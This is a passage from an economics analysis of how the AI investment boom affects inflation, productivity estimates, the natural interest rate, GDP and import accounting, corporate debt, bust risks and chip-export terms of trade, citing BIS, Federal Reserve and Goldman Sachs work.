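*Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026), a St. Louis Fed working paper dated 30 November, puts this mechanism into a model estimated on US data from 1984 to 2019. In the model, a new technology permanently raises firms' potential productivity by 1%. To reach it, firms spend about 7% more on training and reorganisation. Measured total factor productivity, which is output for given amounts of labour and capital, falls by about 0.4% at first, while hours worked rise by 1.4%. Workers in the model spend all their after-tax income, so consumption and inflation also rise. Inflation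 rises because the model assumes that firms must prepare before they can benefit, and this holds even if households don't expect any gains.

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan then asked whether a central bank could fight this inflation without delaying adoption of the technology. If the bank responds much more strongly to inflation, inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less and hours rise by only 0.6%, but firms adopt the technology almost as fast. This result depends on another assumption, that preparation and technology are of little use without each other, so a firm that wants the technology has to build nearly the same amount of know-how whatever it costs to borrow. The economists chose this setting to produce a J-curve. If firms could get half the benefit from half the preparation, higher interest rates might slow adoption more.

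They offer some evidence from bank loans. From early 2023, banks' commitments to lend for investment grew about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the buildout than for the same banks' other borrowers, although the suppliers' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. But these suppliers of hardware and digital services had so many orders that they could afford to pay more for credit. An insurer deciding whether to retrain its staff might react differently to higher rates.

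In another version of the same model, the boom fails. Firms hear that a better technology will arrive in a year and start preparing, but it never comes. They have more know-how than they can use, so they cut investment and need fewer workers. Output falls below where it would have been without the news, and inflation falls below target. A central bank that had raised its policy rate during the boom would then need to lower it quickly.

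### When workers lose income

Automation can also reduce demand, especially if it shifts income to people who spend less of it. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan cite work by Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf in which income shifts from workers, who spend nearly everything they earn, to owners of capital, who save more. The result is an "AI slump" in which workers consume less, firms need fewer hours of labor, and inflation drops below target.

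The possible size of this effect depends on how far automation goes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If workers spend 95 cents of each dollar of income and owners of capital spend 60 cents, moving 15% of national income from workers to owners would reduce consumption by about 5% of national income. Investment would have to rise by the same amount to keep total spending unchanged.

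When Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan modelled automation that requires preparation, the investment boom raised consumption and inflation at first, as in their main case. The direction of the effect on inflation therefore depends on whether firms can replace workers immediately or must first hire people to make the replacement possible.

In the policy brief *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) argue that AI lowers inflation in the short to medium term if demand trails supply and raises it if demand leads. They also consider how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, and argue that a skills mismatch affects which outcome occurs. People who spend a long time out of work cut their spending. According to the 2026 bulletin, however, if the unemployed lack the skills that firms want, vacancies stay open while unemployment rises.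 The natural rate of unemployment then goes up, leaving less slack than the jobless figures suggest.

In the longer run, weak consumption could hold back AI itself. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper from October, argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment and lower the share that consumers buy. Companies developing AI could then run short of customers whose spending makes innovation profitable. For example, if consumers buy 80 of the 100 units an economy produces and automation lowers their share to 60%, output has to grow by a third before they buy 80 units again.

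This argument about growth also bears on interest rates. It depends mainly on the assumption that investment cannot keep expanding for long without consumers to sell to. If that is right, a boom that looks inflationary while firms are building could later leave demand too weak, and the productivity gains might also be smaller. The bottleneck matters less if companies can keep selling mainly to one another.

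### Goldman Sachs: up, then down

The bulletin cites "AI and (measured) inflation: up then down", an analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis, as a sign that AI may already be having a modest effect on US inflation. In May 2026 Abecasis calculated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points over the past year to core PCE inflation, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure excluding food and energy, and would add as much again over the next twelve months (Fortune, 2026). The effect on the core consumer price index, which weights goods and services differently, was only 0.1 points.

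In July, Goldman estimated that AI was adding about 0.2 points to US inflation and expected this to reach 0.5 by the end of the year, compared with an average of perhaps 0.1 in other advanced economies, according to *高盛：AI或引爆美国通胀，存储暴涨是核心推手* (2026) from the Chinese news service 财联社. By October, the estimate had risen to 0.45 points. Goldman then expected the effect to peak at about 0.5 at the end of 2026 and fall to 0.1 by the end of 2027, according to 金十数据's *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026), which cites MarketWatch.

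Software and accessories account for about 0.2 of October's 0.45 points, and Goldman attributes most of that to how statisticians measure their prices. More expensive components for computers and other electronics add about 0.15 points over the coming year, electricity between 0.05 and 0.1, and industrial metals about 0.05. If Goldman is right about software, only a little more than half of the total reflects AI's effect on actual prices.

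AI's contribution to inflation can fall as forecast without any productivity gain. If the price of a memory chip doubles and stays there, it raises annual inflation for twelve months and then adds nothing. Under the forecast, AI would still be adding 0.1 points to inflation at the end of 2027. Goldman expects AI to lower inflation in the long run, but perhaps by less than the technology boom of the 1990s did.

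Goldman's calculation adds up price rises in particular categories, so its main assumption is that the rises are temporary and don't spread to other categories. Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee was less sure in October. He worried that the costs of data centres were spreading to unrelated industries and that inflation was starting to look like the result of too much demand overall. If Goldman is right, most of the price pressure would be gone by 2028, when a rate rise in late 2026 would have its full effect. But waiting for the pressure to fade would allow it to spread if Goolsbee is right.

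### How large the productivity gain might be

The bulletin collects estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity and reports a median gain of around 0.5 percentage points a year. It describes the range as relatively wide.

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take over in that time, a little under 5%, by the cost saving on each, about 14%. AI has improved rapidly since then, which makes the share of tasks the more doubtful of the two figures.

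At the other end, Korinek and colleagues describe, as one of several possibilities, an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. They also surveyed US adults, whose median answers fit a middle scenario in which GDP rises by 8% by 2030. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that a few economists have explored annual growth above 70%, and describes such work as "dabbling in the fantastical future".

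Acemoglu's estimate and the extreme scenario differ mainly in how much work they assume AI takes over and how soon. Past data cannot show which assumptions are right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve staff found only small effects on aggregate productivity so far, but a small effect now would be expected under both Acemoglu's estimate and the J-curve.

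Even the more typical estimates differ enough to cause an interest-rate error. The median gain of 0.5 points a year would make potential output about 2.5% larger after five years, while Acemoglu's estimate would make it less than 0.4% larger. If a central bank relied on the median but Acemoglu was right, it would overestimate slack by about 2% and, under the Taylor rule, set its policy rate roughly one percentage point too low. The opposite mistake would make the rate too high by the same amount.

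### Why lasting gains could raise the natural rate

That calculation leaves the natural rate of interest unchanged, but AI may change it. In *New technology, old questions*, a speech on 13 November, Jefferson (2026) considered what would happen if productivity growth were permanently higher. Firms might then want to invest more and would need more funding, which would raise interest rates. In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) wrote that interest rates could rise over time even if inflation declined.

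Firms borrow what others save. If AI makes more projects profitable, more firms compete for the same savings, and the real interest rate has to rise until some of them give up or households save more. Households that expect to be richer also save less, and textbook models express this second effect in a short equation:

natural rate = impatience + reluctance × growth of consumption

"Impatience" is the return people would need to postpone spending if their incomes never grew. "Reluctance" measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. A half-point rise in long-run growth raises the natural rate by half a point if reluctance equals 1, and by a full point if it equals 2. The effect lasts only as long as the faster growth. If AI raises productivity for ten years and then stops doing so, people will be permanently richer, but the natural rate should return to about where it was.

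Stephen Miran, a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, argued in September 2026 that the prospect of rapid growth explains high real interest rates. The economist Menzie Chinn responded in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) that the link is clear in a very simple model, but that a graph from a 2016 study by James Hamilton and colleagues suggests it may not hold in practice. Demographics, government borrowing and many other factors also move interest rates, so a weak link in past data does not rule out an effect from AI, but it does make the estimate of half a point a rough guess.

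Two economists at the Minneapolis Fed gave reasons to expect a smaller effect for now. Cristina Arellano noted that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. Since the natural rate depends more on consumption, growth in that sector may move it less. Alisdair McKay noted that total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has fallen while spending on data centres has grown. In that case AI firms are using funds that others no longer use, and total demand for savings has barely risen. Arellano still thinks AI raises the natural rate in the short and medium run. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* that it was too early to see exactly how the neutral rate might change.

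The shift of income towards owners of capital would work against Jefferson's mechanism, because they save more of their income and a larger supply of savings lowers the natural rate. With automation on the scale of the extreme scenario, both firms' demand for funding and the supply of savings would be much larger, and it is hard to say which would affect the natural rate more.

If the natural rate rises, it can rise before AI has added to supply. Suppose expectations of faster growth raise the natural rate by half a point and push spending 1% above an unchanged potential output. Under the Taylor rule, the policy rate then rises by one percentage point, half a point for each change. Suppose that two years later potential output has grown by 2% and spending has not risen further. The output gap is then about −1%, which offsets the higher natural rate and returns the policy rate to its starting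 level. If the productivity gain comes later than that, the policy rate has to stay higher for longer.

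## 2023 to mid-2026: The investment boom in output, share-price and debt figures

Economists' models differ on when AI will add to supply, but by 2025 AI spending was large enough to show in national statistics. Companies were building data centres, shareholders were getting richer and lenders were financing a growing share of the construction. Much of the equipment was imported, so a central bank had to work out how much of the spending stayed in its own economy before it could decide what the boom meant for its policy rate.

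### Measuring the AI buildout

In the July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centres and IT factories had reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States and more than 1% in Australia. Statistical offices have no category for AI investment, so economists have to estimate it from other data. For the United States, they start with official construction figures, which exclude the servers inside the buildings. In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) assume that the equipment costs three times as much as the building, a rule of thumb from the consultancy McKinsey. A $25 million building therefore counts as a $100 million data centre. If the true ratio were two or four, the data centre would cost $75 million or $125 million.

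The Australian figure is broader. *Online annex*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, defines it as all capital spending on buildings and equipment in the information, media and telecommunications industries, so it includes telephone networks as well as data centres. The figure does not show that Australia invests more in AI, relative to its size, than the United States does.

Even within the United States, the size of the boom depends on what economists count. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, adds up the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, that run the largest data centres. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), he puts this spending at 1.4% of GDP in 2025, up from 0.3% in 2019, and reports that forecasters expect about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Company accounts include data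 centres in other countries, which construction statistics leave out.

| Measure | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| July bulletin | Data centres with their equipment, and IT factories | 0.8% |
| January bulletin, narrow | The same two categories | 1% (mid-2025) |
| January bulletin, broad | Also other IT equipment and all business software | 5% (mid-2025) |
| Slok | Capital spending by hyperscalers | 1.4% (2025) |

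The forecasts are rougher still. According to the July bulletin, the industry expects global AI investment to grow from $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. If the starting figure is for 2025, spending would have to grow by 43% to 52% a year. The lower forecasts come from Goldman Sachs and the higher ones from the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips and has an interest in high expectations. It is also unclear whether the forecasts are for annual or total spending. A chart in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) places the Nvidia chief's $3–4 trillion on a scale of total spending from 2025 to 2030. Spread over those six years, it would average $500 billion to $670 billion a year, which would mean little growth from the initial $500 billion.

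### Why US demand grew faster than GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, whoever buys it. Statisticians calculate it mostly from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

They subtract imports because the first three items include foreign goods. When a company buys a server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by the price of the server, so GDP doesn't change.

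Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre in the United States. By the January bulletin's rule of thumb, $25 goes to the building and $75 to equipment. If $60 of the equipment is imported, the project adds $100 to domestic demand but only $40 to GDP.

| | Added to domestic demand | Added to imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| US-made equipment | $15 | $0 | $15 |
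| Imported equipment | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| Whole data centre | $100 | $60 | $40 |

The $60 is an assumption, but the World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) reports that most of the high-tech hardware in US data centres is imported and that Taiwan and Mexico benefit most.

This helps to explain why US GDP grew much more slowly than US spending in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, published in August, put GDP growth at an annual rate of just 1.5%. Purchases by US households and firms, excluding inventories, grew by 4.2%. With government purchases included, the figure was 3.3%, according to Haver Analytics.

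Total domestic purchases grew by 3.1% in the second quarter, according to the first estimates. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Economic Growth Slows in Second Quarter, but Domestic Demand Robust* reports that the wider trade deficit took 1.01 percentage points off growth and shrinking inventories took off another 0.67. Subtracting both leaves about 1.4%, close to the published growth rate of 1.5%. Trade therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the gap between growth in domestic purchases and overall growth. Firms met the rest of the demand by selling goods they already had in stock.

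AI equipment explains only part of the trade effect because other imports also grew. But according to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's July FOMC meeting, private purchases also rose faster than GDP, imports grew faster than exports, and high-tech trade remained strong. A central bank would have judged the economy to be booming if it looked only at domestic demand, but slowing if it looked only at GDP.

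### Did AI account for 65% of US growth?

Slok (2026), in *The Daily Spark*, estimated on 19 November that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth over three quarters, or about 65% of the total growth of about 2%. Slok warned that the estimate did not subtract imports and that the net boost was probably "somewhat smaller".

On 25 November the BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The economy had grown at annual rates of 2.1% and 2.2% in the previous two quarters, so it grew by about 2.15% over the three quarters. This lowers AI's share of that growth to about 60%, unless the BEA also raised its figures for AI investment.

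Imports matter much more. The calculation is simple, though nobody knows the right import share:

| Imported share of AI investment | AI's net contribution to growth | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Slok's method) | 1.3 points | 60% |
| 30% | 0.9 points | 42% |
| 60% | 0.5 points | 24% |

Software and computers make up most of Slok's total. Computers are largely imported, but American programmers write much of the software, so the import share is probably lower than for a data centre. The true figure seems more likely to lie between the last two rows than to match the first. AI would then still be a large source of growth, but other spending would account for more than half.

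Published estimates of AI investment's contribution to growth, net of imports, are hard to find. James Hamilton writes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that the net contribution was "more modest" because so much of the spending went on imported goods, but he gives no number. The January bulletin calculates that data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth in the three years after 2022, but says in a footnote that imports may make this figure too high. The BIS annual report cites estimates of about one percentage point for 2025, which use a wider definition of AI investment.

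Slok divides spending that includes imports by growth that excludes them. The World Economic Forum's article instead attributes 80% of the increase in US private domestic demand in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related high-tech spending. Both of its figures include imports, so the comparison is fair, but it describes demand rather than output.

Subtracting imports still doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because the buildout takes workers and funding from other projects. Business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, and investment in computers and related equipment by 37.4%, but investment in housing fell by 3.3%. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) attributes this fall to data centres squeezing out home building. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*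 that construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers.

The July bulletin, by contrast, suggests that AI investment has not displaced housing or public projects. It reports that business investment has grown faster in countries that score higher on the IMF's AI preparedness index, and that total investment is also higher there. But the index measures how ready countries were to adopt AI in 2023, and well-prepared countries may invest more for other reasons. The American figures are more direct evidence, and they suggest some displacement, although high mortgage rates would also have held back housing. On the other hand, Slok's estimate leaves out any spending by people whose AI shares have risen, and that spending may be large.

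### Overheating or new capacity?

If AI investment raises output by 1% more than a central bank forecast, the Taylor rule implies a policy rate half a percentage point higher, provided potential output has not changed. If the new data centres have already raised potential output by the same 1%, the rule implies no increase.

The July bulletin describes a signal problem in which strong activity may come from a temporary investment boom and wealth effects, or from a lasting rise in what the economy can produce. The investment figures are the same in both cases. They record what companies paid for buildings and servers, and nobody can tell from the price how much customers will eventually produce with them.

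Imports make an AI boom less inflationary than one would expect from the demand figures. A server adds the same capacity wherever it was made, so the company in the example gets a $100 data centre while American workers and factories have to produce only $40 of it. But that $40 of production can require trades with few available workers. At the July meeting, several FOMC participants described strong demand for electricians, machinists and engineers, whose wages had risen notably.

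New capacity can also wear out quickly. The BIS annual report lists the speed at which AI infrastructure becomes obsolete as one of the unknowns that will affect the natural rate of interest. If servers last five years and a company buys $100 million of them every year, it will have $500 million of servers after five years. From then on, the same annual spending only replaces old machines. Measured investment stays the same, but capacity stops growing unless each new server does more than the one it replaces.

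Several FOMC participants expected AI investment to raise the growth of potential output in the coming years, but were unsure when and by how much. The Federal Reserve's staff expected GDP to grow slightly faster than potential in 2027, partly because of AI investment, and unemployment to fall slightly. The staff therefore expected the boom to use up some slack before it created more capacity.

Revisions to GDP data add a smaller uncertainty. When the FOMC met in mid-September, the latest official figure for second-quarter growth was 1.5%. By late October, the BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 2.2%. Because these are annual rates, the revision adds only about 0.2% to the level of output, or 0.1 percentage points to the policy rate under the Taylor rule. A mistake about how much AI has raised potential output could easily be several times larger.

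### Share prices and household spending

AI firms' share of the total value of US listed companies rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to the July bulletin. These shares count each AI firm's entire value, including any business that has little to do with AI. If all other companies had kept the same value, this increase would mean that AI firms had slightly more than doubled in value and the whole market had risen by 27%.

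The value of US households' shares has more than doubled since 2010 relative to their income, according to the BIS annual report, so Americans now have more to gain or lose from share prices. If these shares are worth twice a year's after-tax income, a 20% rise in share prices makes households richer by 40% of a year's income. If they then spend 5 cents of each additional dollar of wealth, as Bank of England staff estimate for UK households, their spending rises by 2% of income, or about 1.5% of GDP. If they spent all of this on American goods and potential output stayed the same, the Taylor rule would imply a policy rate about three-quarters of a percentage point higher.

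Consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Baker attributes this mainly to gains on shares, though the figures alone cannot confirm it. At the July FOMC meeting, some participants also thought share prices had supported consumption, particularly among richer households, while inflation was eroding the incomes of poorer ones. Since rich households usually spend less of any gain, the estimate of 5 cents of extra spending per dollar of gains may be too high for this boom.

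Much of what households buy, such as meals and medical care, has to be produced locally. A dollar they spend because share prices have risen (the wealth effect) may therefore put more pressure on American workers and businesses than a dollar spent on data-centre servers, even though its link to AI is less visible in the statistics.

### From cash to borrowed money

Technology companies used to pay for most of their investment from their own earnings. The five biggest hyperscalers planned to invest more than $1 trillion over 2025 and 2026. This spending grew faster than their earnings, so some began to borrow heavily.

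Much of the borrowing is in the bond market. AI firms raised $79 billion from bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025, according to OECD figures in the July bulletin. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that hyperscalers alone issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with maturities of more than five years. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AI accounted for nearly half of the bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, though this figure covers a narrower part of the bond market.

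The other main source is private credit, or loans from specialised investment funds instead of banks. The funds negotiate directly with borrowers and usually hold the loans until they are repaid. Outstanding private credit to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025, or 8% of all outstanding private credit. The total also covers firms classified under "Big Data" and "Cloud Tech", so some of the lending has little to do with data centres.

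Whether higher interest rates can slow the boom depends partly on the kind of debt. A company that has sold a ten-year fixed-rate bond pays the same interest on it whatever the FOMC does. Private credit loans usually charge a margin over a short-term market rate, so their cost follows the policy rate. But a one-percentage-point increase would add only about $2 billion a year to the interest on $200 billion of loans. That is little compared with the hyperscalers' spending, though the increase could hurt a small company with weak finances.

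The January bulletin reports that private credit funds charge AI firms an average margin of 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers. This suggests that lenders see AI firms as ordinary risks, but share prices imply exceptionally high profits. The bulletin concludes that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. They could also both be right, because a lender gets back the same amount whether a company does well or becomes a giant. An uncertain company with a small chance of enormous profits can therefore be an average credit risk and still justify a high share price.

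### How the BIS thinks the boom could end

The BIS published its annual report on 28 June 2026, a month before the bulletin. Unlike the bulletins, the report represents the BIS's own view. It compares the AI boom with those in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and dotcom companies in the late 1990s. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its profits could justify, and then investment fell and a recession followed.

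The BIS compares the AI boom with four booms that ended badly, so the comparison cannot show how often a major technology leads to a bust. Its chart of the five booms also mixes measures, using all private fixed investment in the United States for the 1920s but only hyperscalers' capital spending for the AI boom. A few companies can triple their investment much more easily than an entire country can, so the AI boom looks steeper on the chart than it would on a national measure.

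The BIS also explains why companies might overinvest even if each acts sensibly. If they believe only a few will dominate the market, each has a reason to outspend the others. For example, two companies might compete for a $100 billion market that only one can win. If each invests $40 billion, they gain $20 billion between them. If each invests $60 billion, they lose $20 billion between them. In the BIS's model of such a contest, the industry's total gain shrinks as investment rises. It can become a loss if AI turns out half as productive as expected and some financing deals fail.

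Some of these deals are circular. A chip maker buys a stake in an AI company, which promises to buy its chips for several years. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Hyperscalers also lease data centres from other firms under long contracts that they can end early, so a hyperscaler could cut its costs quickly and leave the owner with the debt. The BIS warns that companies disclose little about these arrangements and that some may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

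The BIS expects a bust to spread in three main ways:

- Suppliers would lose orders. The firms that design and build data centres have relatively weak finances and might be unable to repay their debts.
- Share prices would fall, and households would spend less. US shares make up about 64% of a leading index of global shares, so people in other countries would lose money too.
- Lenders would become more cautious with everyone. Private credit funds also lend to small and medium-sized firms, which provide many jobs and may have few other places to borrow.

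If the United States stopped all the construction that the July bulletin counts, domestic demand would fall by 0.8% of GDP. Because 60% of the spending goes on imports, US output would fall by only about 0.3%, and foreign suppliers would bear the rest. By the earlier calculation, a 20% fall in share prices would reduce spending by about 1.5% of GDP. On this rough comparison, a fall in share prices is probably a greater danger to US output than the loss of construction work, even before credit becomes harder to get.

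The BIS notes that higher interest rates could themselves cause share prices to fall. In November, after prices had begun to fall, Slok described AI shares as "wobbling".

### Reasons to doubt a bubble

Lichtenberg points out that the BIS does not call the boom a bubble, and the January bulletin describes the risks to the economy and financial system as moderate. The rise in AI investment, at about 1% of GDP, was similar in size to the US shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in IT investment in the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

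But a boom's size is a poor guide to the damage when it ends. According to the same bulletin, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average in the year after an investment boom ended. It slowed most after the dotcom boom, one of the smaller ones, possibly because share prices also fell sharply after 2000. The size comparison is also quickly becoming outdated. Slok notes that hyperscalers' expected spending of 3% of GDP is more than twice the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, though still less than half the peak of the housing boom in 2005.

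A stronger argument is that AI's leading companies make money. Federal Reserve staff attributed high share prices to strong corporate profits as well as enthusiasm about AI, and total US corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter. However, an investment boom raises profits while it lasts. If a company pays $100 for chips that cost $40 to make, the chip maker reports a $60 profit immediately, but the buyer spreads the $100 cost over, say, five years and reports only $20 in the first. Their combined profits rise by $40 that year even if the chips earn nothing. Fed staff also found that shares were more expensive relative to expected profits and interest rates than at any time in recent history except the dotcom boom.

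Shortages are better evidence of real demand. The BIS reports growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, which would be surprising if companies already had more data centres than they could use. But it also warns that companies afraid of shortages sign long contracts for future capacity and will lose more if demand disappoints. Demand could be real now and still disappoint later, because current demand doesn't show how much computing power people will pay for in 2030.

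At the start of 2026, only about a fifth of private credit funds had lent to AI-related firms, and these loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. Some funds had lent much more, however, and private credit to AI firms is projected to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, according to the January bulletin. Lichtenberg reports that Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, told the *South China Morning Post* that a correction could unfold "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private lenders that regulators watch less closely than banks.

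## 2023 to mid-2026: Chip exports, trade prices and national income

Most of the hardware in American data centres comes from abroad, so the investment boom also affects other countries' national accounts. South Korea, which makes memory chips, produced only 3.4% more in the third quarter of 2026 than at the end of 2025, but its income could buy about 17% more because memory prices had risen sharply. In the July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues contrast exporters such as Korea with countries that have to import AI equipment at rising prices. In both, figures for trade, output, income and inflation can diverge, and a central bank that relies on the wrong one may set the wrong policy rate.

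### From memory chips to data centres

Making an AI server involves several countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia designs, while Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of Korea make memory chips. Workers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Data centres also need power, cooling and networking equipment, and Mexico supplies the United States with a good deal of all three.

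Customs records don't track this chain well. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States records far fewer imports of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculations, than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. The chips probably enter the country inside graphics cards and servers, which have different customs codes. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other in three categories of computer hardware, but each put most of it in a different category.

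China and Hong Kong have bought around 60% of Korea's chip exports over the past decade, according to Koh (2026) of the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office. Some of those chips go into goods that Chinese factories assemble for other countries, so strong Korean exports to China do not necessarily mean strong Chinese demand.

Assembly also inflates export figures. Suppose a Mexican plant buys parts for $80 and sells the finished server for $100. If the price of the parts rises to $120 and the plant passes on the increase, the server sells for $140. Mexico's exports have risen by 40%, but the plant still has only $20 to cover wages and profit.

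Estimates of AI trade depend on what economists include. The World Trade Organization counts about 100 types of product, from raw silicon to servers, which make up about 15% of world goods trade. De Soyres and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve count only servers, graphics cards and related parts, and put the share at about 2%. Even by this narrow measure, AI exports from Taiwan to the United States reached roughly 14% of Taiwan's GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

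### Waugh's count of American imports

Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, used a language model to compare each of more than 18,000 US customs categories with descriptions of industries and rate its relevance to building and running AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the model rated 645 categories as high, including many that few people would associate with AI, such as refined copper. Computing hardware makes up only about half of the trade in these categories. The rest is mostly electrical equipment, networking, cooling and specialised materials, according to Waugh, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026).

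Waugh (2026) reports in *Trade in AI-Related Products* that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Their value rose by 73% over those two years, while the value of all other imports rose by about 3%. The two groups had grown at the same pace until early 2024.

Some of the 73% has little to do with AI. All copper counts as AI-related, though builders and carmakers use it too. Waugh got similar results with other instructions for the model and with a cruder method that used no model, so the model's quirks are unlikely to explain the findings. These checks do not show how much of the copper went to data centres. Tariffs also widened the difference between the two groups. AI-related goods faced an effective rate of 4.5% in 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods, because exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related goods. Other imports might have grown faster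 under the same treatment.

Waugh calculates that the US trade deficit in goods would have been nearly $200 billion, or 16%, smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. His calculation, which he calls a simple accounting exercise, does not allow for how the rest of the economy would have responded. He and three other economists later built a model that does. In their results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More evidence on the effects of recent tariffs* (2026), US imports would have fallen by 10% and economic activity by 0.7% without the investment boom.

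By 2025, American imports of goods outside the AI boom had hardly grown in two years. Central banks often treat healthy imports as a sign that households and firms are spending freely, but for most goods that inference would have been wrong.

### Higher prices or more chips?

Waugh measures imports in dollars, so his figures rise whether Americans buy more servers or pay more for each one. Aldasoro and colleagues report that export volumes have grown, but that higher prices explain a large part of the increase in exports. They cite US data showing that export prices for goods with high AI content rose markedly over two years, while other export prices fell or barely moved.

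Korean data show the same point more directly, and also how quickly the balance between export volumes and prices can change. In January 2026, Korea's export volume was 28.3% higher than a year earlier, while its export prices were only 7.0% higher (Financial News, 2026). By May, export prices in Korean won had risen 46.9% over the year, Financial News (2026) reported in June. Part of that rise came from the exchange rate, because a chip with an unchanged dollar price brings in more won when the won is weaker.

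Memory chips account for most of the change. AI servers need a lot of memory, and manufacturers could not keep up with demand. Korea's exports of DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 249% in value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *South Korea's Exports Surpass Japan's, Ranking 5th in the World* (2026). Real exports of all goods and services, measured at constant prices, rose by about 12%, based on figures in the *Economic Bulletin* of KDI, a Korean state research institute.

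Separating price from volume is harder for chips than for oil. If a manufacturer replaces a $10,000 server with a $20,000 model that does twice the work, the price of computing has not changed. If the new model does only 50% more work, part of the increase is a higher price for computing. Statisticians have to judge how much of the increase reflects better performance, and their judgement affects real exports and real GDP as well as the price index.

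### How a country can get richer without producing more

A hypothetical country has a GDP of 500. It exports 100 of this, keeps 400 and imports another 100. Export prices then rise by 30% and import prices by 5%, while factories produce the same output as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Home production sold at home | 400 | 400 |
| Exports | 100 | 130 |
| GDP at current prices | 500 | 530 |
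| Imports | 100 | 105 |
| Cost of everything the country uses | 500 | 505 |
| Money left over | 0 | 25 |
| Real GDP | 500 | 500 |

Terms of trade are export prices divided by import prices, and here they improve by 24% (1.30 ÷ 1.05). The country can buy everything it bought before and still have about 25 left, or 5% of GDP. Real GDP measures production, so it does not include this gain. Statisticians record it in real gross domestic income, which measures what a country's production can buy.

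Inflation measures also diverge in the example. The GDP deflator, which tracks the prices of everything a country produces, rises by 6% because it includes exports, while the prices of what the country uses rise by only 1%.

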